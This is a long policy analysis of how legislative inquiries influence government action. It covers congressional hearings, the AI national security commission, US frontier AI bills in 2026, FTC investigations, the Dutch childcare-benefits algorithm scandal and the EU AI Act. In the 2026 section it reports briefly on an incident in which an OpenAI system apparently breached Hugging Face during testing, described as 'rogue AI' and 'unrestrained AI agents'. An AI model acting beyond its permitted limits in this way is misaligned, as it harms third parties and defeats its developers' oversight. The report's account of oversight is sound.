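American agencies have no general duty to reply to committee recommendations, so there are usually no replies to count. They must, however, supply information. Kosar's *Agencies' responsibilities to inform Congress* quotes a statute that requires an agency to give the House committee overseeing government operations any information it requests on matters within the committee's remit. Any seven of the committee's members can also make the request. An agency could comply with this statute without acting on any of the committee's recommendations.

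Members of Congress write laws themselves, so many of their recommendations are addressed to Congress rather than to the executive. Whether these are accepted depends on whether colleagues vote for a bill.

Congress can also influence the executive without issuing a report, through laws, budgets, letters and hearings. An agency may respond to a letter or a hearing by quietly changing what it does, so researchers have to look at the agency's later behaviour.

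### Whether agencies repeat a failing after a hearing

Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, first compiled a list of problems that Congress could have examined, including those it ignored. The list covered 1991 to 2012 and drew on reports by inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies), the Government Accountability Office's yearly lists of management problems, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. More than 80% of its 14,431 entries came from inspectors general.

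Feinstein coded each failing by agency and by one of 42 subjects, such as poor management of grants or leniency towards a regulated industry. A failing counted as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within twelve months, and as recurring if the same agency and subject appeared on the list again in the following twelve months.

A simple comparison of failings that had hearings with those that did not would be misleading, as Feinstein shows with four problems at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator. In 2000, after the public learned that faulty Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the regulator to build a database of defect reports and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. By January 2002 it had done neither. Its inspector general also criticised the regulator for overspending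 and for not having its analysts check each other's work.

At a hearing the next month, members of Congress attacked the regulator over the database and the tyre-pressure rule. It finished the first phase of the database within nine months, but the rule was still incomplete in September 2004, after a court had struck down the first version. Members did not press the other two problems. The regulator had already improved its checking, which required few resources for a team of eight analysts, but it continued to overspend. It therefore solved one of the two problems that members attacked and one of the two that they did not press.

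To make a fairer comparison, Feinstein paired each failing that had a hearing with one that did not. Both failings in a pair concerned the same subject in the same two-year Congress and were as similar as possible on nine other characteristics, including press attention, the type of agency, and how far apart the agency, the committee and Congress were politically.

Failings recurred in 40.9% of cases without a hearing and 33.3% of cases with one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or an 18.5% relative reduction. The reduction was between 7.3% and 22.9% for every combination of president and House majority in the period, although two of these estimates were not statistically significant. Hearings seemed to work about as well when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided.

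At these rates, a committee can reasonably claim credit for only roughly one in nine of the failings that do not recur after its hearings. If it holds hearings on 100 failings, about 67 will not recur, but about 59 would not have recurred even without a hearing. The hearings account for the other eight or so.

Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 recurrences a year, but the two recurrence rates imply only about 18 when applied to the roughly 236 failings a year that had a hearing. The 236 is uncertain because the article gives 5,202 both as the number of hearings and as the number of failings that had one. The two counts are unlikely to be equal, since 401 of the hearings matched no failing on the list.

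The evidence is weaker for politically contested subjects, such as agencies' rules, their treatment of the industries they regulate, and the conduct of political appointees. The estimated reduction for these subjects was 14.6%, which could be due to chance. Most complaints about how an agency handles AI companies would belong in this group.

### The selection problem

Committees choose which failings to examine, and pairing removes only the differences a researcher can measure. Selin and Moore (2023) note in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that earlier research found institutional, individual, policy and partisan motives behind congressional investigations. Feinstein acknowledges that the data omit some factors, such as a donor's interest in a subject or a member's pet cause.

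The way members choose hearings could bias the result either way. Hearings would look more effective than they are if members who want an easy win choose problems that an agency is about to fix, and less effective if members choose the most stubborn agencies.

Feinstein also found that committees were more likely to hold a hearing when their political views were close to those of the whole House. This is probably because a committee needs Congress to pass a law or cut a budget to punish an agency, so agencies have less to fear from a committee that could not win the vote. If so, the 18.5% applies mainly to hearings backed by a credible threat. But Feinstein did not test why hearings worked, and public embarrassment may be enough to change what some officials do.

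The measure of recurrence is also crude. An agency could fix one problem and then be criticised for a different one with the same code, which would count as a recurrence. It could also leave a problem unfixed and escape notice because its inspector general had moved on to other issues.

### Investigations and presidential approval

Hearings can also put pressure on a president. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006 with presidents' approval ratings, allowing for the possibility that unpopular presidents attract more investigations. They report in a summary for LSE (2014) that 20 extra days of hearings, a large increase, lowered approval by two to three percentage points. In their survey experiment, accusations of misconduct did more damage when people read that a congressional committee had made them.

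Any one hearing has a small effect. If the effect is proportional to the number of days of hearings, a single day lowers a president's approval rating by a little over a tenth of a point. Presidents may also be less vulnerable now than they were for most of that period. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, noted that the 1987 investigation of the Iran-contra affair weakened Ronald Reagan's influence in Congress, but that polarised parties may limit such effects today. A Brookings article on the House's plans to investigate the Trump administration also predicted that many of the investigations would have no significant effect.

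Lower approval could make a president more willing to change policy, but Kriner and Schickler's paper measures only approval. Its findings also cannot be applied to hearings aimed at companies, because AI executives do not depend on voters the way a president does.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of August 2018. It serves here as a comparison because it was not a committee. Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) described its task as assessing AI for military and national security purposes, including questions of ethics and international law. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

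Unlike most committees, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) stayed in existence for months after its final report to promote its recommendations. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, the commissioners concentrated on getting specific proposals into the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. This was a good choice because, as *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains, the act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year, so a proposal that gets into the final text will almost certainly become law.

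Congress then required a government response to this one report, as British practice does for every committee report. Under the defence act for 2022, the Defense Department had to report to Congress on the commission's recommendations, including what it was doing about them and how much it was spending on each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

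The most impressive figure for the commission's influence is unreliable. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), which summarises an article in *WIRED*, reports that more than 190 laws in 2021 included the commission's recommendations. Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year, so the figure probably counts separate clauses, or bills that had not passed.

Counts of AI provisions vary even for a single act. For the defence act for 2026, ETO, a project that tracks technology policy, lists 37 sections related to AI, while Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions. Anyone measuring the commission's success would also have to decide what to count.

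### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

In May 2024 four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. They had held nine private forums with executives, academics and campaigners, and they left the Senate's committees to write the laws.

The bipartisan House task force on AI, chaired by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, published its report in December 2024. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) gives the number of recommendations as 89, while the law firm Steptoe counts 85.

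The task force said it was "unreasonable" to expect Congress to act immediately (Elkind, 2024, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*). It ended its work when it delivered the report, which Lawfare described as a starting point for the next Congress. Like the temporary Lords committee of 2018, it left nobody responsible for pursuing its recommendations.

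No official tracker covers these three sets of recommendations, apart from the Defense Department's reports on its share of the commission's proposals. The table follows eight of the main recommendations, and matching them to later events takes some judgement.

| Source | Request | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission | A senior steering committee on new technology at the Pentagon | The defence act for 2021 allowed one | Law, but optional |
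| AI commission | Subsidies for making chips in America | Congress funded them in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Law |
| AI commission | A White House technology council led by the vice president | President Biden did not create one | Nothing |
| AI commission, then Senate roadmap | $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence | Congress had not provided it by 2024, when the senators repeated the request | Nothing |
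| Senate roadmap | A comprehensive privacy law | The leading bill stalled in 2024 | Nothing |
| Senate roadmap | Consider a law on sexual deepfakes | The Take It Down Act of 2025 | Law |
| Senate roadmap | Work out when to require tests of AI models before release | Several bills; the White House told developers to hire outside auditors | Executive action, no law |
| House task force | Flexible regulation, sector by sector | No general AI law | No change needed |

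The successes in the table are weak evidence of influence. Congress had approved the chip subsidies in principle in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage helped secure the funding. Victims' families and the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the deepfake law. The steering committee is better evidence, because the commission had promoted this specific idea and few others cared about it. But according to Stanford HAI's summary, the act allowed the defence secretary to set up the committee without requiring it.

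The subject and the type of bill seem to have mattered more than the quality of the inquiry. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT had been in the annual defence act. The act for 2026, for example, created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. These laws mostly cover the government's own use of AI. Requests to regulate private developers have had no comparable bill to which they could be added.

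### Incidents and bills in 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a test of whether an incident can turn inquiries into law. This has happened before in Congress, which passed a tyre safety law in the same year that the Firestone deaths became national news. The table compares what Congress and the executive did about frontier AI in 2026.

| Date (2026) | Congress | Executive |
|---|---|---|
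| 4 June | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a draft AI bill | |
| July | They introduce the FRONTIER Act on 23 July | |
| Summer | Eleven AI bills get through House committees | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an investigation |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions | |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | News breaks of the FTC investigation |
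| Mid-October | | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Early December | Three frontier AI proposals are on the table, none of them law | The White House sets a 31 December deadline for developers to hire safety auditors |

The first of the three proposals began before the attack. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act of July would have set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

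Obernolte's role is the clearest link between an AI inquiry and a frontier bill. Chairing the task force gave him knowledge and contacts he could use in drafting a law. But his task force had favoured regulation by sector, while the FRONTIER Act applied one set of rules to the largest developers, whatever their models were used for. The inquiry may have influenced the bill more through its chair than through its recommendations, and counting recommendations would not measure that influence.

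Senators of both parties reacted quickly once they knew more about the attack. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Other senators sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Within a week, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

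The hearing on 30 September was less productive than the letters suggested. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and a law professor told senators that existing law might offer some ways to hold developers liable. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would help China take the lead. That disagreement is a serious obstacle, because agreeing on what went wrong does not settle whether to restrict developers.

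*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that, as of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved had reached a vote of the full House. Committees can approve a bill fairly easily, but party leaders decide which bills the House votes on.

By early December, however, the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

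- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, now Trahan's, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

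All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the June draft would have done so for three years. The incidents probably explain much of this change, but advocacy groups were also campaigning for binding standards, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections.

Five months after the attack, the incidents had led to stronger bills but no law. The 2000 tyre law had advantages that the AI bills lack. It followed more than a hundred deaths, and a regulator already existed to take on the new duties. The AI bills would first have to create a regulator. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

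Time is also short, because any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the new one. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Companies are also trying to shape the legislation. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers as weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

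The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models. If companies hire outside auditors by 31 December, one safeguard that members of Congress have been asking for will exist without a law, though a later administration could drop it just as easily.

### Hearings and the Federal Trade Commission

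The FTC enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could investigate AI companies without waiting for Congress. On the day of the Senate hearing, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was looking into both companies. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed the subpoenas. These dates alone do not show that the senators pushed the FTC into acting.

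But the investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so the hearing did not start it, and Hawley's letter of 10 September probably did not either. The simplest explanation is that the Senate and the FTC were responding separately to the same incidents. Hawley's inquiry could still have affected how quickly the FTC moved or what it asked for, since the agency depends on Congress for its budget and its officials expect to testify before it.

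A study like Feinstein's could easily miscode this case. If a newspaper had criticised the FTC in August for being too lenient with AI companies, and did not repeat the criticism in the following year or so, the data would show a failing, then a hearing, then no recurrence. The comparison between pairs corrects for this only if agencies were just as likely to start work unprompted on the failings that Congress ignored.

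Two earlier FTC investigations of AI also give mixed evidence. In July 2023, two months after Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, the press learned that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. But a campaign group had already filed a complaint with the agency in March. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affected children, five days before Hawley held a hearing on the subject. Hawley had opened an investigation of Meta's chatbots the month before, so the agency may have expected the hearing. The FTC's internal files would show when and why its staff decided to act, but the agency keeps its investigations confidential.

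## Decisions traced back to an inquiry: the Netherlands and the European Union

The FTC may have acted on AI companies partly because its officials expected questions from Congress. Counting recommendations doesn't capture this kind of influence, but researchers can sometimes detect it by reconstructing how a single decision was made.

Officials have published enough about two decisions to try to trace them back to an inquiry. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned a month after a parliamentary committee reported on a benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. In the European Union, the Commission proposed the AI Act six months after the European Parliament asked for a law on AI ethics.

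### Influence that counts of recommendations miss

The table describes the seven other forms of influence that Russell and Benton identified, as the Nuffield Foundation (2011) lists them, with suggestions for where to look for each.

| Form of influence | How it works | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to debate | A report or hearing changes what politicians and the public argue about | Speeches and news coverage |
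| Drawing evidence together | The committee puts scattered facts in one place | Later documents that cite the report |
| Spotlighting | A neglected subject moves up a minister's list of priorities | Budgets, staffing and ministers' meetings |
| Brokering | Departments find out through an inquiry what others are doing | Letters between departments |
| Accountability | Ministers and officials have to explain their decisions | Transcripts of hearings |
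| Exposure | The committee brings a failing into the open | Sworn evidence and released documents |
| Generating fear | Officials avoid decisions they could not defend to a committee | Usually nowhere in public |

Generating fear, which leads officials to anticipate a committee's reaction, may be the most important of these. Benton said that government insiders often ask themselves "how would this look if exposed by the committee" and change policy accordingly.

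Suppose a benefits department plans to let an AI system choose which claimants to investigate. An official wonders how the minister would defend a biased system in front of a committee, and persuades the department to test it for three months. The tests find a fault, which the department fixes before launch. No committee examines the system, because nothing has gone wrong. Even a study like Feinstein's would record no influence, because it starts from failings that somebody noticed.

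The official may have written nothing down, and any note would probably be confidential advice to a minister. Even the official may not know whether the committee mattered more than the newspapers or the courts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interviews, where officials may want to appear careful and committees like to hear that they are feared.

Expecting scrutiny can also lead officials to hide a problem. After a meeting in 2019, lower-ranking Dutch officials suggested leaving an internal memo on the childcare scandal out of the files to keep it out of answers to parliament and freedom of information requests. Senior officials did not object, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021). The memo came out by chance in October 2020, after questions from Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament. These officials too were reacting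 to scrutiny they expected, but they changed the records rather than the policy.

### What the Dutch algorithm did

Since 2005 the Dutch government has helped parents pay for childcare through an allowance. A department of the tax authority pays it out and reclaims it if necessary. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits. Ministers demanded tougher action on fraud, and the department began checking more claims before paying them.

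*Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) describes how applications were selected for checks. A risk-classification model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect ones. Officials then checked these by hand and could ask parents for more documents. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In its reply to the committee, the Dutch government (2021) admitted that a foreign or second nationality alone had made parents more likely to be checked.

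Officials used the model only to select which parents to check. Most of the damage came from the rules they applied afterwards. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who received €12,000 and failed to pay €200 of the required personal contribution could owe the full €12,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a repayment plan based on what the parent could afford. That parent would then have to pay €500 a month for 24 months, and the authorities could seize the family's car or force the sale of its home.

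Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare organisation of fraud. The law had no hardship clause to let them make exceptions. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court for such cases, had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because a department paying so many benefits had to process them mechanically.

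A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the parents it selected would still have faced ruinous debts for small errors. The government's decisions on compensation therefore need to be traced separately from its decisions on algorithms.

### What others had found before the committee reported

The committee did not discover the discrimination. The House had left the tax authority's blacklists, and risk profiles that used nationality, out of the committee's remit. The data protection authority had investigated the use of nationality, and most of the scandal's other elements were also public by the time the committee started work in July 2020.

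| Date | Who | What they found or decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | The tax authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness |
| October 2019 | Council of State | Its rulings ended the "all or nothing" approach |
| November 2019 | Government's advisory committee on benefits | The tax authority had shown institutional bias |
| March 2020 | The same advisory committee and the government's auditors | The problems went well beyond the Ombudsman's case |
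| 2020 | Data protection authority | The risk model had discriminated by nationality |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee | The treatment of parents was an "unprecedented injustice" |

Journalists, notably at the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw*, had pursued the story for years. In its reply, the cabinet thanked the committee for its report but credited a few persistent people in journalism, the legal profession, parliament and the government itself with bringing the full scandal to light.

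The committee also examined political responsibility, questioning ministers, former ministers and senior officials under oath from 16 to 26 November 2020 and using its powers to demand documents. Several politicians testified that they had not known how officials were treating parents. The committee concluded that no leading politician or official had recognised how serious the problems were. It blamed parliament for passing an inflexible law and the courts for upholding the harsh practice.

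### The resignation and the payments

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The committee caused this if the cabinet would otherwise have stayed until the March general election, and there is fairly strong evidence that it would have. The cabinet had survived every earlier finding, losing only one junior minister, in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte wanted to remain in office to deal with the pandemic. Rutte (2021), in *Statement by Prime Minister Mark Rutte on the government’s resignation*, called the committee's report "uncompromising but fair" and presented the resignation as taking political responsibility for what it described.

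Lodewijk Asscher's departure as Labour leader a day before the government collapsed added to the pressure, according to *Dutch government collapses in fall out from child benefit scandal*. Asscher, the social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, was one of the main subjects of the inquiry. His departure is therefore better understood as an effect of the inquiry than as a rival explanation for the collapse.

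The resignation had little effect on the cabinet, however. With the election two months away and ministers staying on as caretakers, Atlantic Sentinel's *Dutch Government Falls Over Child Benefits Scandal* (2021) called it largely symbolic. The committee probably brought down the government, but Rutte's party won the election, and a year later he was leading a new cabinet of the same four parties. A count of accepted recommendations would leave out the resignation, because the committee had not asked for it.

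On 22 December 2020, five days after the committee's report, the cabinet widened its compensation scheme. It promised €30,000 to every parent harmed by the "all or nothing" approach or the excessive pursuit of fraud, without waiting to settle each case. The inquiry did not create the scheme, since the cabinet had decided earlier that year to compensate parents. But in its January reply, the cabinet described the payments as the start of its follow-up to the committee's findings. Five days is very little time to design such a payment, so officials had probably prepared it during the hearings. That would make it an anticipated reaction to the inquiry, unless they had been planning a flat payment anyway.

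The reply also promised to replace the system of allowances. The cabinet expected this to take years, and later cabinets postponed it. Action on official secrecy was simpler. The committee had complained that ministries gave parliament late, incomplete and sometimes inaccurate information, and noted that earlier committees of inquiry had found similar weaknesses. Rutte promised to publish the documents behind government decisions and a list of the decisions taken at each cabinet meeting. The earlier criticism had not led to that promise, so this inquiry probably prompted it.

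### Later decisions on algorithms

Parliament debated the report on 19 January 2021, and most of the inquiry's influence on algorithms came through that debate. Members can propose motions, which ask the government to act but do not bind it. Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) argued in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s* that removing nationality from a model was not enough, because a system could still discriminate by birthplace, postcode or internet address. They asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and birthplace in all of its risk models, including self-learning ones. They also wanted a public register of the government's algorithms, with the purpose and data behind each one. A separate motion asked for a plan to clean up tainted data and risk models throughout government.

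The table sets out the main decisions that followed or accompanied the inquiry.

| Decision | Authority the government cited | Other possible causes | The inquiry's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take nationality out of the benefits risk model | None; listed as done by January 2021 | Data protection authority's investigation | Little or none |
| Review risk models across government, from 2021 | The two motions | Social affairs ministry's existing review | Extended the review to other ministries |
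| Public algorithm register, December 2022 | Two motions, one from the January debate | City registers; Amnesty International's campaign | Probably brought it forward |
| Algorithm supervisor, January 2023 | Coalition agreement of December 2021 | Members' proposals since 2019 | Indirect at most |

The Dutch government (2021) accepted the request on risk models only in part. In a letter of 8 April 2021, it said that dropping nationality altogether would obstruct services for diplomats and foreign students and make some immigration work almost impossible. It therefore read the motions as applying only to unlawful or improper uses. Ministries then had to find the models that used such data, test each use, stop the improper ones and tell the people affected.

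The social affairs ministry had started a similar review before the committee reported, so the inquiry's contribution was to extend it to the rest of government. In a December 2024 letter, the Dutch government (2024) called *Unprecedented injustice* an important reason for the clean-up. Its internal auditors had found that ministries took steps to make the review accurate and complete, and that ministries with improper uses had acted on them. But ministries had tested for improper use in different ways, so a model that one ministry dropped might have passed at another.

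The register is the clearest case of a new AI policy that came out of the inquiry. In a July 2022 letter on Amnesty's recommendations, the Dutch government (2022) traced its plan for a register to Klaver's motion. A later motion called for compulsory registration. The register went online on 21 December 2022. In Australia, by contrast, the Prime Minister announced the AI regulator before the committee recommended it.

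The inquiry does not deserve full credit for the national register, because parliament would probably have obtained one eventually without it. Members had been pressing the government on algorithms since 2019, when Middendorp and Drost (2019), in *Motie van de leden Middendorp en Drost*, made requests about a planned guideline for their use by public bodies. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam had already set up registers, and the ministry drew on their experience. The scandal and the debate on the report gave members a reason to demand a national register immediately and made it hard for a caretaker cabinet to refuse.

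The register also fits Russell and Benton's finding that governments grant requests for disclosure more readily than requests for large changes. Ministers created the register but narrowed the ban. Registration was voluntary at first, and ministries later agreed to enter all their high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025.

The algorithm supervisor has a weaker connection to the inquiry. The Dutch government (2022) said in December 2022 that the coalition agreement had promised one, and that the data protection authority would take on the work with an extra €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year in 2026. Supervision of algorithms had been under discussion since at least 2019, when *Menselijke grip op algoritmen*, by the member of parliament Middendorp, proposed a taskforce to work out how it should operate. Researchers whose findings the government sent to parliament had found no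 legal gap in supervision and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. The coalition parties probably created one anyway because of the scandal, which they would have had in mind even without the inquiry.

Renske Leijten, who had sat on the inquiry committee, objected in *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023) that the new authority would work as an "expertise centre" on algorithms rather than as a true supervisor. According to Computable, the responsible minister replied that the authority could impose fines, and pointed to the €2.75 million it had fined the tax authority over the nationality data. Leijten's pursuit of the subject two years later was a form of follow-up, though by an individual member.

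Parliament also decided that the first inquiry had left an important question open. *Unprecedented injustice* had mostly established what happened in the scandal, so a second committee examined how it could have happened, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. All eight committee members drafted the conclusions and recommendations, but the 2023 election had left only three of them on the committee by the time it completed its report. Few were therefore left to press the new government on the report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

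### What the European Parliament asked for

Another motion from the January 2021 debate called for a legal framework for public agencies' use of AI and algorithms. The Dutch government (2021) replied that existing law applied to algorithms, and that it would consider changes once it had seen the European Commission's proposal on AI, which it expected that March.

The Commission, the EU's executive, normally has the sole right to propose EU laws. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of the European Parliament's members can request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. A British select committee is also owed an answer, but Parliament's request comes from the whole house and can specify what the law should contain.

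Parliament made two such requests about AI on 20 October 2020, both prepared by its Legal Affairs Committee. One asked for a regulation (a law that applies directly in every member state) on the ethics of AI and robotics. It passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The other, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), covered who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The website *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights* describes both, along with a third resolution on intellectual property.

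The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Commission proposed rules on liability in September 2022 and abandoned the proposal in 2025.

| Subject | Parliament's request, 2020 | Commission's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General approach | Strictest duties for high-risk AI | The same | Law in 2024 |
| Checks on high-risk systems | National authorities assess them and issue an ethics certificate | Most developers assess their own systems | Law in 2024, largely as proposed |
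| Environment and gender equality | Legal duties | Mainly voluntary codes of conduct | Mainly voluntary |
| Individuals' rights | A right to redress for harm | No right to complain under the Act | Right to complain, added in negotiations |
| Harm from high-risk AI | Operators liable without fault, with compulsory insurance | Easier for victims to prove fault | Withdrawn |

The ethics request looks like a great success when measured by whether requests are accepted. A parliament asked for a large change, and the government proposed it within six months.

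### The promise that came first

In July 2019, as the candidate for Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen had already pledged to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. She took office that December. The Commission missed the deadline, but in February 2020 it published a white paper for consultation. The paper proposed rules for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, with checks before a system reached the market. When Parliament voted in October, the Commission's proposal was already due in early 2021, according to Wired-Gov's *AI rules*.

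Parliament's request caused the AI Act only if the Commission was otherwise ready to drop or shelve its plan, and nothing on the public record suggests that it was. The heads of the member governments had also discussed AI at a summit at the start of October. The AI Act cites the summit's conclusions alongside Parliament's resolution in a footnote that *Recital (5)* reproduces. The citation shows that the drafters wanted to present the law as a response to both, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without either.

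If Parliament still shaped the proposal's content, the proposal should contain ideas that appeared in Parliament's request but not in the white paper. The main ideas shared by the request and the proposal, such as the focus on high-risk systems and human oversight, were in the white paper eight months before the vote. The proposal left out most of the ideas more distinctive to Parliament, such as the ethics certificate and binding duties on the environment. The requests that the House of Lords made largely alone in 2018 were no more successful.

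Parliament had made an earlier formal request in February 2017, when it asked the Commission for a law on robotics that included rules on liability. The Commission responded with an AI strategy in 2018 and expert groups, but proposed no law on the subject for four years. Members had long complained that few of their formal requests led to a proposal. By the time Parliament made a related request in 2020, the Commission president had promised to propose an AI law and, more generally, to answer Parliament's formal requests with legislation. This time a bill came within months. The comparison is rough, because AI had also become a more pressing subject, but it suggests that a formal request alone was not enough.

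Parliament may have had more influence on the promise itself. Von der Leyen needed its members' votes to become president, and won with only nine more than she required. She had good reason to offer members things they had been asking for, including AI legislation, which they had sought since 2017. If that is why she made the pledge, Parliament's influence came from its power to elect the president, with the 2017 request as a guide to what its members wanted. Only her campaign's papers could show whether she had the request in mind.

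Parliament also had power over the final text because the law needed its approval. During the negotiations it won individuals the right to complain, and it negotiated rules for general-purpose AI models with the member governments. Neither its 2020 request nor the Commission's proposal had dealt specifically with those models, which are now the main concern in debates on frontier AI. Parliament's closest equivalent to a British inquiry, a special committee on AI, finished only in 2022, a year after the Commission's proposal.

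The Dutch scandal may also have had a small effect on the law. The Commission wanted developers to enter high-risk systems in an EU database. In the July 2022 letter about its own register, the Dutch government said it was pressing for the organisations using such systems to register too, so that citizens would know where the systems were in use. The final Act requires this of most public authorities. Campaigners had wanted the same, so the Dutch inquiry is at best a distant cause among several.

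### The liability request

The case that Parliament influenced the Commission is stronger for the liability proposal than for the AI Act. Von der Leyen's 100-day pledge had covered the ethics of AI but not compensation for victims, and she had also promised to answer Parliament's formal requests with legislation. However, the Commission had been studying AI and liability since at least 2018, with its own expert group, and published a report on the subject alongside the white paper. Parliament's request made a difference if the Commission would otherwise have only updated the EU's existing law on defective products, which it was doing anyway. The public record does not show whether it would have stopped there.

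The proposal was also much milder than the request. Parliament wanted operators of high-risk AI to pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong, and to insure themselves against it. The Commission proposed only that courts could order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. A coder using Russell and Benton's scale would probably rate the request "partly accepted".

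The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. That leaves the updated law on defective products, which the EU adopted in 2024 and member states must apply from 9 December 2026. People harmed by defective AI software will be able to claim from its manufacturer without proving fault, but the law does not give them the claim against operators that Parliament requested.
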